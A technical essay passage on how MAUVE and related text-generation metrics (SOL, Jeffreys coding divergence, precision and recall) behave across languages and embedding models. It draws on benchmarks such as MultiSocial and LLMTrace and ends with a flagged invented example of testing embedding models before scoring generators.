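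GPT-2's last-token embedding reflects which tokens are likely to come next, which are pieces of Cyrillic letters after Bulgarian text and English words after English text. Texts in different scripts should therefore have very different embeddings, and k-means will probably separate a mixed collection by script before it separates good writing from bad.

In a collection with only one foreign language, the clusters may depend heavily on how each text ends, because GPT-2 Large draws mostly on nearby tokens. Ten tokens cover seven or eight words in English but little more than one in Hindi. If the token limit cuts a text off, the last token may be only part of a letter, and the model is then mainly predicting the missing bytes.

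All of this is inferred from how the model works. The inference is most convincing for scripts that GPT-2 breaks into bytes, and less so for French or Italian, where the tokens are larger and the model has learned some of the language.

### When a bad generator scores 1

Suppose people write Hindi in a formal and a colloquial style equally often, so P = (0.5, 0.5). A generator writes formally 90% of the time, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). If the embedding model separates the two styles, the score is 0.67, as in the original two-cluster example. If it can't tell them apart, both styles fall into a single cluster, so P and Q are identical and the score is 1.

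Partial failure is more likely than complete failure. Suppose the embedding model puts some share of the texts in the wrong cluster, at the same rate for both styles and both collections. The human histogram stays at (0.5, 0.5), because equal numbers of texts move in each direction, but the generator's histogram moves towards the human one.

| Texts in the wrong cluster | Generator's histogram | MAUVE score |
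|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.67 |
| 10% | (0.82, 0.18) | 0.85 |
| 25% | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.97 |
| 50% | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |

An embedding model that is right three times out of four might seem adequate, but it hides most of this generator's fault.

Collections that mix languages can hide much worse faults. Suppose half of the texts are in Hindi and half in Russian, in both collections. The generator's Russian is perfect, but its Hindi is nonsense. With separate clusters for good Hindi, nonsense Hindi and Russian, the histograms are P = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5). The curve then has the points

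$$x(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)^{2.5}, \qquad y(\lambda) = \lambda^{2.5}$$

and the area under it is about 0.09. If the clusters follow language alone, both histograms are (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 1. It would still be 1 if the Russian were nonsense as well.

This is the extreme case. With the usual 500 clusters and only two languages, k-means has to split the text in each language into many clusters, and some of those splits may separate human from generated text. The score is close to 1 only if the splits within each language are mostly unrelated to the generator's faults.

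### When the alphabet decides the score

The same sensitivity to script can also give a good generator a low score. People often type Hindi in Latin letters, especially in messages. Suppose 30% of the human texts do this, and a generator matches people in every other respect but always uses the Hindi script. If the clusters follow script, then P = (0.7, 0.3) for the human texts and Q = (1, 0) for the generated ones. The score is 0.57, lower than the 0.67 for the generator that overuses the formal style.

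Stray English has a similar effect. If a fifth of a generator's Hindi texts contain enough English to fall into a cluster of their own, and no human texts do, the score is 0.75 even if the rest match the human texts perfectly. With the last-token embedding, a single English word at the end of a text might be enough. Punctuation could also matter, because Hindi sentences traditionally end with a vertical bar but some writers use a full stop instead.

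These are real differences between P and Q, so a lower score is correct by MAUVE's definition, but an English-dominated embedding model can give them too much weight relative to other faults. With such a model, MAUVE could score a generator that writes fluent Hindi with occasional English words at 0.75, and one that writes only nonsense in pure Hindi at nearly 1.

### Comparing scores between languages

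If a generator scores 0.90 in English and 0.95 in Hindi, it may write better Hindi than English, or the embedding model may miss more of its faults in Hindi. Comparing the two scores requires at least a human-human baseline in each language, because a perfect generator wouldn't necessarily get the same score in both.

A language with fewer available texts gets either a noisier score or fewer clusters. The test set of *MultiSocial*, a benchmark of social-media posts, has 11,730 texts in English and 219 in Scottish Gaelic. These totals include both human texts and the output of seven generators, so only about 27 of the Gaelic texts are human-written. At MAUVE's default of one cluster per ten texts, those 27 would form two or three clusters.

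The sources of the human text can also differ between languages. Hindi news articles and general English web pages will form different clusters, and the same generator may be better at news. For a fair comparison, the texts in both languages should come from similar sources and cover about the same amount of content, which requires a different token limit for each language.

A human-human baseline would not expose an embedding model that ignores the quality of Hindi text altogether, because two human samples would still get a high score, and so would the generator. Detecting this would require damaging the same texts in the same way in several languages and comparing how far the scores fall. No controlled test of this kind has been found for MAUVE, so the size of the bias in any particular language is unknown.

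### MultiSocial: 22 languages in one score

*MultiSocial* covers 22 languages and reports one MAUVE score for each of its seven generators. Its description of the measures lists multilingual BERT as the model for BERTScore but doesn't specify the embedding model for MAUVE.

The generators paraphrased each human post three times in a row, with instructions to stay in the same language, so the two collections should have nearly the same mix of languages. If the clusters followed language alone, all seven scores would be close to 1. The scores are between 0.025 and 0.108, so the clusters must also have captured other differences.

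Length may be one of them. The human posts average about 13 words, while those from Gemini, which has the lowest score, average 71. With 500 clusters, there would be about 23 per language, enough to separate short posts from long ones. These results count against the simplest version of the argument, that an embedding model sorts a multilingual collection only by language. They don't show whether the clusters capture writing quality.

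Language switching doesn't seem to have determined the scores either. An automatic detector classified 6% to 23% of the generated posts as being in a different language from the original. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate but the second-highest MAUVE score. Much of the apparent switching is probably detection error, since the detector is unreliable on short, informal posts and GPT-3.5's rate was below 1% on news articles.

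### LLMTrace: English and Russian

Tolstykh and colleagues report that they computed MAUVE for *LLMTrace* with multilingual BERT, on samples of up to 1,000 pairs of texts per generator. Seven generators appear in both languages.

| Generator | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.341 | 0.301 |
| DBRX | 0.293 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.287 | 0.234 |
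| o3 | 0.244 | 0.102 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.236 | 0.200 |
| Command R | 0.177 | 0.163 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and only o3 moves by more than one place. This is the closest these benchmarks come to a cross-language comparison, and it suggests that multilingual BERT's embeddings reflect similar differences in both languages. Six of the seven scores are lower in Russian. The generators may write worse in Russian, but the human texts also come from different sources in each language, and neither language has a human-human baseline.

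The overall scores are even less informative. English and Russian score almost the same when Tolstykh and colleagues sample by generator, but English scores 0.1675 and Russian 0.1887 when they sample by type of prompt.

T5's Russian score of 0.997 is probably a result of small samples. The other generators all score below 0.4, though most are far newer and larger than T5. The Russian comparison has 30 generators but only 26,162 pairs, so some generators had fewer than 1,000 pairs. With a few dozen pairs, there would be only a few clusters, and almost any generator could score close to 1.

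*LLMTrace* reverses the MAUVE scale, but results from its own detector support the standard reading, in which higher scores mean text closer to human writing. The detector is a language model that Tolstykh and colleagues trained to tell machine text from human text. The five English generators whose text was easiest to detect have an average MAUVE score of 0.22, and the five hardest average 0.35. In Russian the averages are 0.10 and 0.25, though some of those scores may come from small samples.

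### An English model applied to Russian

*LLMTrace* also uses RoBERTa embeddings for a separate measure, each text's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings within a text vary. Tolstykh and colleagues acknowledge that using this English-centred model for Russian may introduce bias, but they kept it so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

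| Language | Human text (standard deviation) | Machine text (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.19 (1.87) | 9.91 (1.64) |
| Russian | 6.98 (0.82) | 7.06 (0.69) |

The intrinsic dimension of human text, measured with RoBERTa, differs by about 2.2 between the languages, three times the gap between human and machine text in English. In Russian, human and machine text differ by only 0.08. Yet the trained detector, which uses a different model, separates them almost as well in Russian as in English, with an accuracy of 96% to 99% in every Russian text category. Human and machine texts in Russian therefore do differ, but in ways that barely affect the intrinsic dimension measured with RoBERTa.

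We would expect this result if RoBERTa represented Russian in less detail than English, but it doesn't prove that. The Russian and English collections contain different texts and mostly different generators, and the detector may use features unrelated to intrinsic dimension.

Tolstykh and colleagues take a low value of a score based on these dimensions, 0.0032 for Russian and 0.0189 for English, as a sign of high-quality machine text. The score is

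$$\big|\,\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, m) - \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, h)\,\big|$$

where h and m are the distributions of the dimension in human and machine text. This is zero whenever the two divergences are equal, however large they are. For h = (0.9, 0.1) and m = (0.1, 0.9), each divergence is about 1.76, but the score is zero. A low value is therefore weak evidence that machine text resembles human text, in either language.

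### Multilingual embedding models

A multilingual embedding model fixes much of the length problem. Multilingual BERT's window is 512 tokens, half as long as GPT-2's, but it fits about twice as much Hindi text because its premium for Hindi is 1.78.

An efficient tokenizer doesn't guarantee that the model understands the language equally well, though. *mT5* (2020), the paper on a multilingual version of T5, reports results on XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained each model only on English examples, then tested it in 15 languages. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

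| Model | English | French | Russian | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 80.8% | 73.4% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 49.7% |
| XLM-R | 88.7% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| mT5-Large | 89.4% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.4% |

XLM-R loses 17 points between English and Swahili, and multilingual BERT loses 31. Part of this loss may come from training only on English examples, because a model could represent Swahili well but in a way that doesn't match what it learned from them. The test also doesn't measure how well the models separate good writing from bad. Still, a model that does this much worse in Swahili is probably also worse at detecting faults in Swahili text.

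Newer models such as Qwen3-Embedding are probably better, but it is hard to say which is best for a given language. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) studied results from MTEB, a public benchmark and leaderboard for embedding models. They grouped data sets on which the models' results were highly correlated, drew one data set from each group, and checked whether the ranking of the models changed. They also ranked the models using 15 ways of combining the results.

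For French, MTEB has four data sets that test clustering, the task closest to how MAUVE uses embeddings. Three of them are so highly correlated that together they provide little more information than one. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b stayed near the top under every ranking method Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used. The instruction-trained version of multilingual E5 was in the best group, while the plain version ranked low and its rank varied a lot. The name "multilingual E5" alone therefore doesn't identify a paper's embedding model precisely enough.

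The best model varied by task. BGE-M3 was the most reliable at finding translations in all five languages that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues examined closely (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish). There is hardly any evidence for most languages, since 798 of the 1,037 languages in the data appear in only one data set.

Even a reliable ranking of embedding models would be only a rough guide to choosing one for MAUVE. The clustering tests mostly measure how well a model groups texts by subject, such as news topics or scientific fields. A model can score well on them and still put fluent and clumsy articles about the same subject in the same cluster.

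The ability to find translations is an even more doubtful reason to choose an embedding model. A model that does this well gives a text and its translation similar embeddings, so its clusters are less likely to group texts by language. If it did this perfectly, a generator that answered every Hindi request in English could score 1. If the clusters did group texts by language, the same generator would get the minimum of 0.004, however good its English was. It is simpler to report the share of texts in the wrong language separately, as both *MultiSocial* and *LLMTrace* do, and to compute MAUVE for one language at a time.

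Using a better model is still sensible because GPT-2 is a weak model of Hindi, and Hu and colleagues found that weak models can inflate MAUVE even on English text.

### Comparing words and grammar directly

A generator can also write correct sentences in another language that sound translated from English. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) measures this in English, French and Chinese without text embeddings. Its two measures compare whole collections of human and generated text, as MAUVE does, one by vocabulary and the other by grammatical structure.

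Spanish shows why frequencies matter. Spanish speakers usually leave out the word for "I" because the verb already shows who is speaking, whereas English requires it. Suppose people include the pronoun in 20% of first-person sentences and a generator includes it in 60%. Each generated sentence may be grammatical, so a reader rating them one at a time might find nothing wrong. But the distributions (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.086, similar to the 0.102 of the two-cluster example in which MAUVE gives 0.67. An embedding model could easily put sentences with and without the pronoun in the same cluster, since they mean the same thing.

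Such measures are also easier to interpret. A vocabulary comparison can list the words a generator overuses, while a low MAUVE score doesn't show what is wrong with the generator. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* used its measures to study how training data, prompt language and decoding method affect naturalness. It also found that training models on pairs of more and less natural texts consistently improved their scores on both measures.

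They describe the measures as free of the biases that external embeddings introduce. The measures do avoid those biases, but other tools can introduce similar ones. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends before it can count them. Comparing grammatical structures usually requires a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Parsers are generally better for English than for languages with little annotated text, and they make more mistakes on unusual sentences.

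Vocabulary also depends on subject, so the two collections need to cover the same topics. If the human texts are about politics and the generated ones about cooking, the measure will show a large difference even if both are natural. A vocabulary comparison also can't detect nonsense made of the right words in the right proportions. For example, shuffling all the words in a French text leaves its vocabulary unchanged. Shuffling only the order of its sentences preserves both the vocabulary and the grammar of each sentence.

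## Measures with other representations, and tests for an embedding model

MAUVE represents each text as a single embedding, then replaces the embedding with the cluster it belongs to. Some other measures use the embedding model's states at every token, and one uses the text's raw bytes instead of an embedding model. Precision and recall use MAUVE's embeddings but compare individual texts without clustering them.

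### SOL: a cloud of points for each text

SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) keeps the embedding model's state at every token, so a 500-token text becomes 500 points. With GPT-2 Large, each point has 1,280 coordinates.

Finding the cheapest way to turn one collection of clouds into another would be very slow. With 5,000 texts on each side there are 25 million pairs of clouds, and each pair is a transport problem of its own. On a straight line, however, transport only requires sorting: the smallest number on one side goes to the smallest on the other, and so on. SOL therefore reduces every text to a single number, and does so in many random ways:

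1. Pick a random direction and measure how far each token's state lies along it. The cloud becomes a list of numbers, one per token.
2. Sort the list, cut it into 64 equal parts and average each part. Texts of any length now have 64 numbers.
3. Draw a random smooth curve with 64 values, multiply it by the sorted list entry by entry, and average the products. The text is now one number, z.
4. Do this for every text, sort the human and the generated numbers separately, and average the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.
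5. Repeat with 1,024 directions, each combined with 1,024 curves, and average the results.

In symbols, with n texts per collection, d dimensions, A directions and B curves,

$$\mathrm{SOL}^2 = \frac{d}{A B}\sum_{\text{directions, curves}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z^{P}_{(i)} - z^{Q}_{(i)}\right)^2$$

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest number in a collection.

SOL differs from mean pooling because of its random curves. If every curve were flat, SOL would depend only on the token averages. Suppose the tokens of one text lie at −1, −1, 1 and 1 along some direction, and those of a second text all lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so mean pooling doesn't distinguish the texts in this direction. A curve with the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 gives z = 0.75 for the first text and 0 for the second.

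Sorting discards the order of the tokens, but their states still contain it. In a left-to-right model, each state depends on everything up to its token. If different beginnings always have different states, only identical texts have the same cloud. *SOL* uses this to prove that the exact distance is zero only for identical collections. The proof doesn't cover the version the paper recommends, which uses Dream, a model that reads in both directions. It also doesn't cover the estimate from a finite number of directions and curves.

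SOL has no maximum score, so it can distinguish bad text from far worse text. With Dream, a second sample of human web text scores 2.07, an ordinary left-to-right generator 22.2, and the diffusion model MDLM 36.4. FMLM scores 79.0 when it writes a whole text in one step. Dream requires only modest extra computation. *SOL* reports that computing the states on one graphics card took 71 seconds for GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds for Dream. The comparison then takes about a second with 1,024 directions and curves, or 19 seconds with the 8,192 recommended for Dream.

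### Does SOL agree better with people?

*SOL* reused the human ratings from the 2021 MAUVE study and generated new texts from the same eight GPT-2 generators. The table gives the worst-case Spearman correlations with the ratings of how human-like the text was, at two maximum text lengths. The raters saw at most 256 tokens.

| Embedding model | MAUVE, 1,024 tokens | SOL, 1,024 tokens | MAUVE, 256 tokens | SOL, 256 tokens |
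|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.952 |
| Dream | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.976 |

SOL leads in every row, but only by the equivalent of one to three swaps between adjacent generators in a ranking of eight. Its lead is less consistent on how interesting the text was. With Dream at 1,024 tokens, SOL and MAUVE tie at 0.762. With OLMo 2 at 256 tokens, MAUVE leads by 0.786 to 0.762, although the paper describes SOL as better on all three questions at that length.

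*SOL* used only 1,698 of the 3,240 ratings because it followed the 2021 study's published analysis code and left out answers that took 25 seconds or less. Dream's strong results on these eight generators are one of the reasons for recommending it, so they aren't independent evidence for the recommendation.

Much of SOL's sensitivity doesn't depend on the clouds. *SOL* compared its distance with a simpler one that averages the states of each text and then uses the same sorting method. For ten kinds of damage, the table's figures appear to show how many times larger the distance was than the distance between two undamaged human collections. Four of the ten are below.

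| Damage | Averaged states | SOL |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling selected words | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| Moving a phrase | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Reordering sentences | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Duplicating some parts and deleting others | 8.8 | 8.6 |

SOL responded more strongly to nine of the ten, typically by a quarter to a half. This gain is useful, but anyone who already has averaged embeddings can get most of it by replacing the clusters with a transport distance.

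SOL still depends on the embedding model. *SOL* scored GPT-2 Large's text at several sampling temperatures, and the text closest to human text was sampled at 1.0 with embeddings from GPT-2 Large and Dream, but at 0.9 with embeddings from OLMo 2 and Qwen3. Some models fail outright. With NeoBERT, the distance fell by about 6% when the rate of inserted nonsense strings rose from 20% to 50%. Absolute values also differ between models, and the distance between two collections of human text is 0.20 with GPT-2 Large and 2.07 with Dream. All of the paper's data sets are in English, so a model that represents Hindi poorly could distort SOL's results just as it distorts MAUVE's.

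### Jeffreys coding divergence: counting extra bits

Jeffreys coding divergence, which Franca and Tong introduced, relies on compression rather than an embedding model. A compressor that gives the next bit a probability q needs −log₂ q bits to store it, so text that it predicts well takes less space.

Franca and Tong fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts. They then use both to encode 512 further texts from each collection, and count how many bits the wrong compressor wastes. If q_P and q_Q are the probabilities that the two compressors give to a text, the measure has two directions:

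$$D_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ human}} \log_2 \frac{q_P(x)}{q_Q(x)}}{\text{bytes of human text}}, \qquad D_{\text{fidelity}} = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ generated}} \log_2 \frac{q_Q(x)}{q_P(x)}}{\text{bytes of generated text}}$$

The coverage direction estimates KL(P‖Q), the Type II error, and the fidelity direction estimates KL(Q‖P), the Type I error. The published score is the average of the two estimates.

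The compressor reads the text as a stream of bits. For each pattern of up to 20 preceding bits, it counts how often the next bit was 0 and how often it was 1. If n₀ zeros and n₁ ones have followed a pattern, it predicts a zero with probability (n₀ + ½)/(n₀ + n₁ + 1), the same add-one-half rule that MAUVE's smoothing uses. It then blends the predictions from short and long patterns, with weights that depend on how well each predicted the fitting texts.

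In Franca and Tong's small example, the patterns of length 0, 1 and 2 predict a zero with probabilities 0.611, 0.700 and 0.625. Their weights are 0.667, 0.185 and 0.148, so the weighted average is 0.63, and storing a zero takes 0.67 bits. The counts stay fixed after fitting. If the compressor kept updating them, it would adapt to the other collection and the measured gap would shrink.

ELF-M, a diffusion model, loses 0.050 bits per byte on fidelity and 0.181 on coverage. For a text of 5,000 bytes, the compressor for human text uses about 250 extra bits on ELF-M's writing, while ELF-M's compressor uses about 900 extra bits on human writing. ELF-M therefore writes plausible text, at least locally, but leaves out part of what people write. Plaid, another diffusion model, is nearly balanced, losing 0.075 on fidelity and 0.085 on coverage. A symmetric score such as MAUVE can't distinguish these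 two cases.

Part of ELF-M's coverage cost could come from sparse counts. Many of the possible 20-bit patterns never appear in the 512 texts used to fit the compressor, and even fewer appear if the texts have a limited vocabulary. Franca and Tong acknowledge that this affects human and generated text differently. They also give no score for a second human sample. That score should be close to zero, because compressors fitted to two human samples of equal size should predict further human text equally well on average. Without knowing how much it varies around zero, it is hard to say how small a coverage cost is meaningful.

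The bigger limitation is the short memory. Twenty bits hold two and a half English letters, at one byte each. By the last bit of a letter, seven of the twenty belong to that letter, which leaves about one and a half earlier letters. The measure can detect bad spelling and unusual letter combinations, but not a story that contradicts itself. On LM1B, the set of shuffled news sentences, the diffusion model RDLM has the best Jeffreys coding divergence of all the trained generators, but it also has the worst generative perplexity (319.9, with the next worst at 139.2) and a MAUVE score of only 0.071.

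### Bytes in other scripts

A byte-level compressor needs no tokenizer, and because it learns each language from the collections under test, no English training data biases it. Franca and Tong tested it only on English, so the claims below about other scripts are inferred from how computers store them.

The compressor's memory holds fewer letters when each letter takes more bytes. Its two and a half bytes hold one and a quarter Russian letters, but less than one Hindi letter. Nearly all Hindi letters also start with the same two bytes or differ there by only one bit. When the compressor reaches the third byte, which carries most of the information, those two bytes fill sixteen of the memory's twenty bits, leaving only four for the previous letter. The measure would then reflect how often each Hindi letter occurs, and very little of which letters follow one another. A generator that wrote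 random strings with the right letter frequencies could get a good score.

Dividing by the number of bytes makes scores hard to compare between languages too. If a generator wastes 0.3 bits per letter in both English and Hindi, its score is about 0.3 in English and 0.1 in Hindi.

A simple remedy for a small alphabet is to replace each letter with a one-byte code before fitting the compressors, and to report bits per letter. This gives Hindi the same memory as English, but it doesn't work for Chinese, which has thousands of characters. A longer memory is another option, but Franca and Tong warn that it leaves more patterns without data.

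### Precision and recall for text

Nearest-neighbour precision and recall also measure the two kinds of error separately, but they use embeddings. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside a ball around some human text, and recall is the share of human texts that fall inside a ball around some generated text. Precision got worse as GPT-2 models got larger.

Pillutla and colleagues found other odd results on the same web text. Precision rose with the length of the text, although longer generated text tends to wander. Recall was highest for nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, which cuts off the least likely tokens, although they expected it to be highest with no cut-off. The fault also appears with images, where the oldest of four StyleGAN generators scored as the most realistic on precision.

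Pillutla and colleagues don't explain these trends. One likely cause is that the balls have very different sizes. If four human texts are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and each ball reaches to the nearest other human text, the balls around the first three have a radius of 1 and the ball around the text at 10 has a radius of 8. A generated text at 17 then counts as human-like although the closest human text is 7 away, while one at −1.5 doesn't count although a human text is only 1.5 away.

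Unusual human texts therefore have large balls, which can contain odd generated text. This could explain the high precision of small models and ancestral sampling, which produce more odd text, but it doesn't explain the trend in recall. Ancestral text is more scattered, which should make the balls around it larger and raise its recall, but its recall was lower.

Le Bronnec and colleagues applied embedding-based precision and recall to language models again in 2024, to assess quality and diversity separately. According to *SOL*, they reduce the dimension of the embeddings with PCA, fitted to the human and generated texts together, and keep 90% of the variance. They also introduced a check in which the experimenter removes known topics from a collection or adds new ones.

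*SOL* adapted their method to compare two ways of sampling from one diffusion model. It fitted PCA only to a separate set of human texts, so neither sampler could influence the representation. It also added coverage, the share of human texts whose ball contains at least one generated text. Unlike recall, coverage doesn't use balls around generated texts, so a generator can't improve its score by scattering its output.

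| Sampler | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.5% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| With revision of earlier tokens | 80.0% | 69.3% | 76.1% |

All three improved in each of three repetitions. SOL's own distance also improved, falling from 21.6 to 19.0 with Dream. The gain in coverage is sensitive to the size of the balls, dropping from about 1.9 percentage points to 0.25 when they reach to the tenth neighbour instead of the fourth. The experiment also used last-token embeddings from GPT-2 Large, which mostly reflect how a text ends. The results support using precision and recall to compare two samplers of the same model, but the experiment doesn't test whether these measures now rank small and large models correctly.

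### How far the measures disagree

Franca and Tong scored twelve trained generators on web text with six measures that compare whole collections. Three were MAUVE, Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD) and the Fréchet distance on GPT-2 Large embeddings. The other three represent text quite differently. Gradient moment (GM) compares how the two collections would change GPT-2 if it trained on them. The energy distance (ED) uses hand-built features, such as the entities a text mentions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses sequences of three to five characters.

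All six put FLM, FMLM and CoBit-M in the last three places. The table gives the ranks of the other nine generators, calculated from the published scores.

| Generator | MAUVE | GM | JCD | ED | Fréchet | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right baseline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Plaid | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| RePlaid | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ELF-M | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| MDLM | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
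| LangFlow | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| SEDD | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Duo | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| SDTT | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

Plaid ranks anywhere from first to ninth, depending on the measure, and LangFlow's rank varies just as much between JCD and the energy distance alone. These two measures have a Spearman correlation of about 0.55 across all twelve generators and about −0.07 across these nine, so they agree on which generators are bad but hardly at all on which are good. JCD and the Fréchet distance have a correlation of about −0.5 across the nine, though several of the Fréchet distances are too close together for their order to mean much.

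Two of the measures also give word lists better scores than a trained model. By the Fréchet distance, the sampler that strings together common phrases beats CoBit-M (623.6 against 716.3, where lower is better). By MMD, the sampler that repeats its first half beats both CoBit-M and FMLM. CoBit-M deserves a poor score because its texts overlap heavily, but a measure that gives better scores to random words should be checked against another measure.

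Different measures can give very different results for the same texts. Greedy last steps cut Duo's MAUVE score from 0.836 to 0.492, a large decline, but raised its SOL distance by less than 5%, which indicates only a slight decline.

Franca and Tong recommend reporting several measures with different representations, along with ratings from an AI judge and checks on variety. That is sensible, but averaging the ranks into one number would hide disagreement among the measures. For example, Plaid has an average rank of 4, but it comes first on two measures and ninth on another.

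### Testing an embedding model before use

Because the embedding model strongly affects the scores, it makes sense to test it on human text before scoring any generator. The tests below work for MAUVE, SOL or any other measure that uses embeddings. It is best to set the pass marks in advance, because a team that has already seen the scores may be tempted to keep the embedding model that favours its own generator.

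The first step is to score one set of human texts against another, and to repeat this with several different draws. The spread of the scores shows how large a difference must be to stand out from sampling variation. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts in each set. They prefer texts of 512 tokens or more, because MAUVE often can't separate shorter ones reliably.

The next test is to damage one of the samples by known amounts, replacing or shuffling a few words and then more, at the start, in the middle and at the end. The score should get worse as more words are changed, and by about the same amount in all three positions. *SOL* makes its word-level changes before tokenization, so that every embedding model gets the same damaged text.

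An embedding model needs more than balance between positions. To even out a left-to-right model, *SOL* tried giving OLMo 2 each text twice in a row and using only the states from the second copy. Damage at the start had raised the distance by 88% and damage at the end by 4%. With the repeated text, the figures were 59% and 118%, so the imbalance shrank but changed direction. Under the modified version, text sampled at a temperature of 1.3 came out closest to human writing, although such a high temperature normally makes text less coherent. A test that also includes a few generated collections whose ranking is already clear is therefore worthwhile.

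Damaging words tests only for Type I errors. Removing a known topic from one sample and filling the gap with texts on the remaining topics tests for Type II errors. *SOL* did this with news in small steps, starting at 1%, and averaged the results over five draws. Removing a whole topic has a known effect on MAUVE. If the topic makes up a quarter of the human text and the clusters separate it perfectly, the score should be about 0.66, or slightly less with sampling noise. A score of 0.95 would mean that the embeddings hide most of the loss.

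All of this should be repeated with a second and a third embedding model, from families that differ in design and training data, and neither model should be related to any generator in the comparison. Two sizes of GPT-2 would probably fail to detect the same problems. Each language also needs its own tests, which should damage the same share of words in every language rather than the same number of tokens.

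### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A publisher wants to compare two generators, X and Y, that write recipes in English and Hindi. It has 6,000 human recipes in each language, a quarter of them desserts, and uses MAUVE with 2,000 texts per side. Embedding model A reads left to right and was trained mostly on English. Embedding model B is multilingual and reads in both directions.

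Light damage replaces one word in ten within a third of the text, and heavy damage replaces every second word in that third. Repeated draws change the scores by about 0.01.

| Test | A, English | A, Hindi | B, English | B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Light damage, start | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Light damage, middle | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
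| Light damage, end | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Heavy damage, start | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Heavy damage, middle | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Heavy damage, end | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Desserts removed | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The damage tests show weaknesses in model A that the human-human baseline does not show in either language. In English, model A responds mostly to damage at the end of a recipe, and in Hindi it barely responds to any damage. It also does not detect the missing desserts in Hindi, where the expected score was near 0.66.

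Model B passes in both languages. It is somewhat less sensitive in Hindi, where heavy damage at the start lowers the score by 0.27 instead of 0.36, so the publisher shouldn't conclude that a generator writes better Hindi than English because its Hindi score is higher. Model C, which is also multilingual but comes from a different family, passes the same tests.

Only now does the publisher score the generators.

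| Generator and language | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Hindi | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Y, Hindi | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| X, English | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Y, English | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In Hindi, model A puts X slightly ahead, but it failed the Hindi tests. B and C both put Y well ahead, so the publisher can choose Y for Hindi with some confidence. In English, the results from B and C disagree by more than the noise, although both models passed the tests. X and Y probably have different faults that B and C weight differently. Tests with more specific damage, such as wrong quantities or cooking steps in the wrong order, might reveal these faults. Otherwise the publisher will have to ask people to read the English recipes.
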